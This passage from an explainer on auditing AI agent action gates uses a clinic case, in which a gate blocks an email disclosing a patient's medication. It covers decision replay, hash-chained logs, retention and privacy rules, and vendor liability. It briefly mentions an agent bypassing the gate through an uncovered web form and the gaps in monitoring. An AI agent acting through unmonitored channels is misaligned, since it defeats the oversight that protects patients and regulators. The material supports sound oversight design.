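2. She retrieves version 12 of the rule from the archive and confirms that it matches the fingerprint in the entry.
3. She runs that version on the stored action and facts. It refuses the email, as it did in October.
4. She removes the chart from the facts and runs the rule again. It now allows the email, so the chart was the reason for the refusal.
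5. She compares the facts with other records. The patient database shows that the agent opened the chart at 10:39, the consent form mentions only dates, and the mail server has no message to the employer that day.

The replay must use the facts as they stood in October. If the patient signed a broader consent in January, a replay with current data would allow the email and make a correct refusal look like a mistake. The clinic also has to archive each version of the rules with the code that evaluates them, because a new version of the software could interpret the same rule differently.

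A checker model's decision is harder to replay because the same inputs can produce a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. The log should therefore keep the model's version, its instructions, all its inputs and its original decision. The auditor can then judge whether the decision was reasonable, even if she can't reproduce it.

### Protecting the log, and the patient from the log

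The auditor's first step relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Each entry's fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint as well as the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If an administrator changes entry 4,182, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The clinic can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. The administrator could then rewrite only the entries added since the last one was sent without being caught. This method reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, so the clinic also needs a backup of the log.

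The SEC's record-keeping rule, 17a-4, requires brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system whose audit trail is complete enough to re-create an original record after someone changes or deletes it.

How long to keep the log depends on the work. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and three years is a common minimum for brokers' communications. HIPAA requires clinics to keep certain security documentation for six years. It sets no period for raw activity logs, but six years would be a cautious choice for the clinic's decision log. Old versions of the rules have to be kept as long as the log, because a decision can't be replayed without the rules that applied when it was made.

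A long-lived log also creates a privacy risk. The gate stopped the sentence about the patient's medication from reaching her employer, but a log with the full text would keep a copy for six years, and engineers and auditors might read it. Even without the text, an entry showing that an agent opened someone's psychiatric notes reveals that the notes exist.

The clinic can store the text separately in encrypted form, with tighter access, and put only a fingerprint of it, called a hash, in the log. An ordinary hash doesn't protect short values such as birth dates. People alive today have only about 40,000 possible birth dates, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match in moments. A hash that also uses a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

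Separate storage also lets the clinic delete the text earlier without breaking the chain of fingerprints, but the auditor can then no longer check what the agent tried to send. The clinic might keep the text of refused and high-risk messages longer than the text of ordinary reminders. Whoever decides this should involve the privacy manager, since the people who run the gate will usually want to keep everything.

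### What a perfect log leaves open

The auditor has shown that the gate refused this email and that the mail server didn't send it, but the employer may still have learned something from the clinic in another way. A receptionist might have mentioned the medication on the phone, or the agent might have used a web form that the gate doesn't cover. An unbroken chain of entries proves that nobody removed an entry, but not that every action produced one. To find out, she would have to check other sources, starting with the phone records and the agent's network traffic.

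A replay also can't show that the rule was right. The basic-economy rule in Yu and colleagues' airline test would give the same wrong refusal every time, with an accurate log of each one. To find that error, the auditor has to compare the rule with the original policy. Similarly, the log can prove that the doctor's account approved a form at 4:15 p.m., but not that the doctor read the form.

For a regulator, the log is only part of the evidence. The clinic should also be able to produce the signed policy, the tests it ran before installing each rule, the results of its attention checks on reviewers, and a list of the ways of bypassing the gate that it has found and closed. These records are better evidence of supervision than even a large number of log entries marked "allowed".

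### When a vendor supplies the agent or the gate

In the FCA's view, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether they built it or bought it. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters the regulator would use existing rules to hold bosses responsible.

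A bank's executives don't have to check every payment themselves. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the senior managers regime has always allowed delegation and outsourcing. Executives do need evidence that oversight is effective, and a vendor's assurance that its gate is safe would be weak evidence without the bank's own tests.

The vendor can have duties too. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent moves money or arranges loans for consumers, the company may itself be carrying on a regulated activity. A vendor that handles patient data for the clinic is usually a "business associate" under HIPAA. It needs a contract that limits its use of the data, and it is directly liable for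 some violations. The clinic keeps its own obligations to the patient.

The EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer, but a deployer can become a provider. If the clinic bought an agent to book appointments and then used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the agent would become a high-risk system and the clinic could take on the provider's duties.

Contracts settle much of what the law leaves open, including who pays for a mistake. Policy Authority suggests asking whether the customer can set its own limits on the agent and suspend it immediately, without waiting for the vendor's support staff. The clinic should also ask for notice before the vendor changes a rule or the model behind a checker, and for prompt reports of incidents. If the vendor runs the gate, the clinic needs its own copy of the decision log and every version of the rules, in a format that other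 software can read. Otherwise, if an audit happens after the contract ends, the evidence may belong to a vendor that has no reason to provide it.
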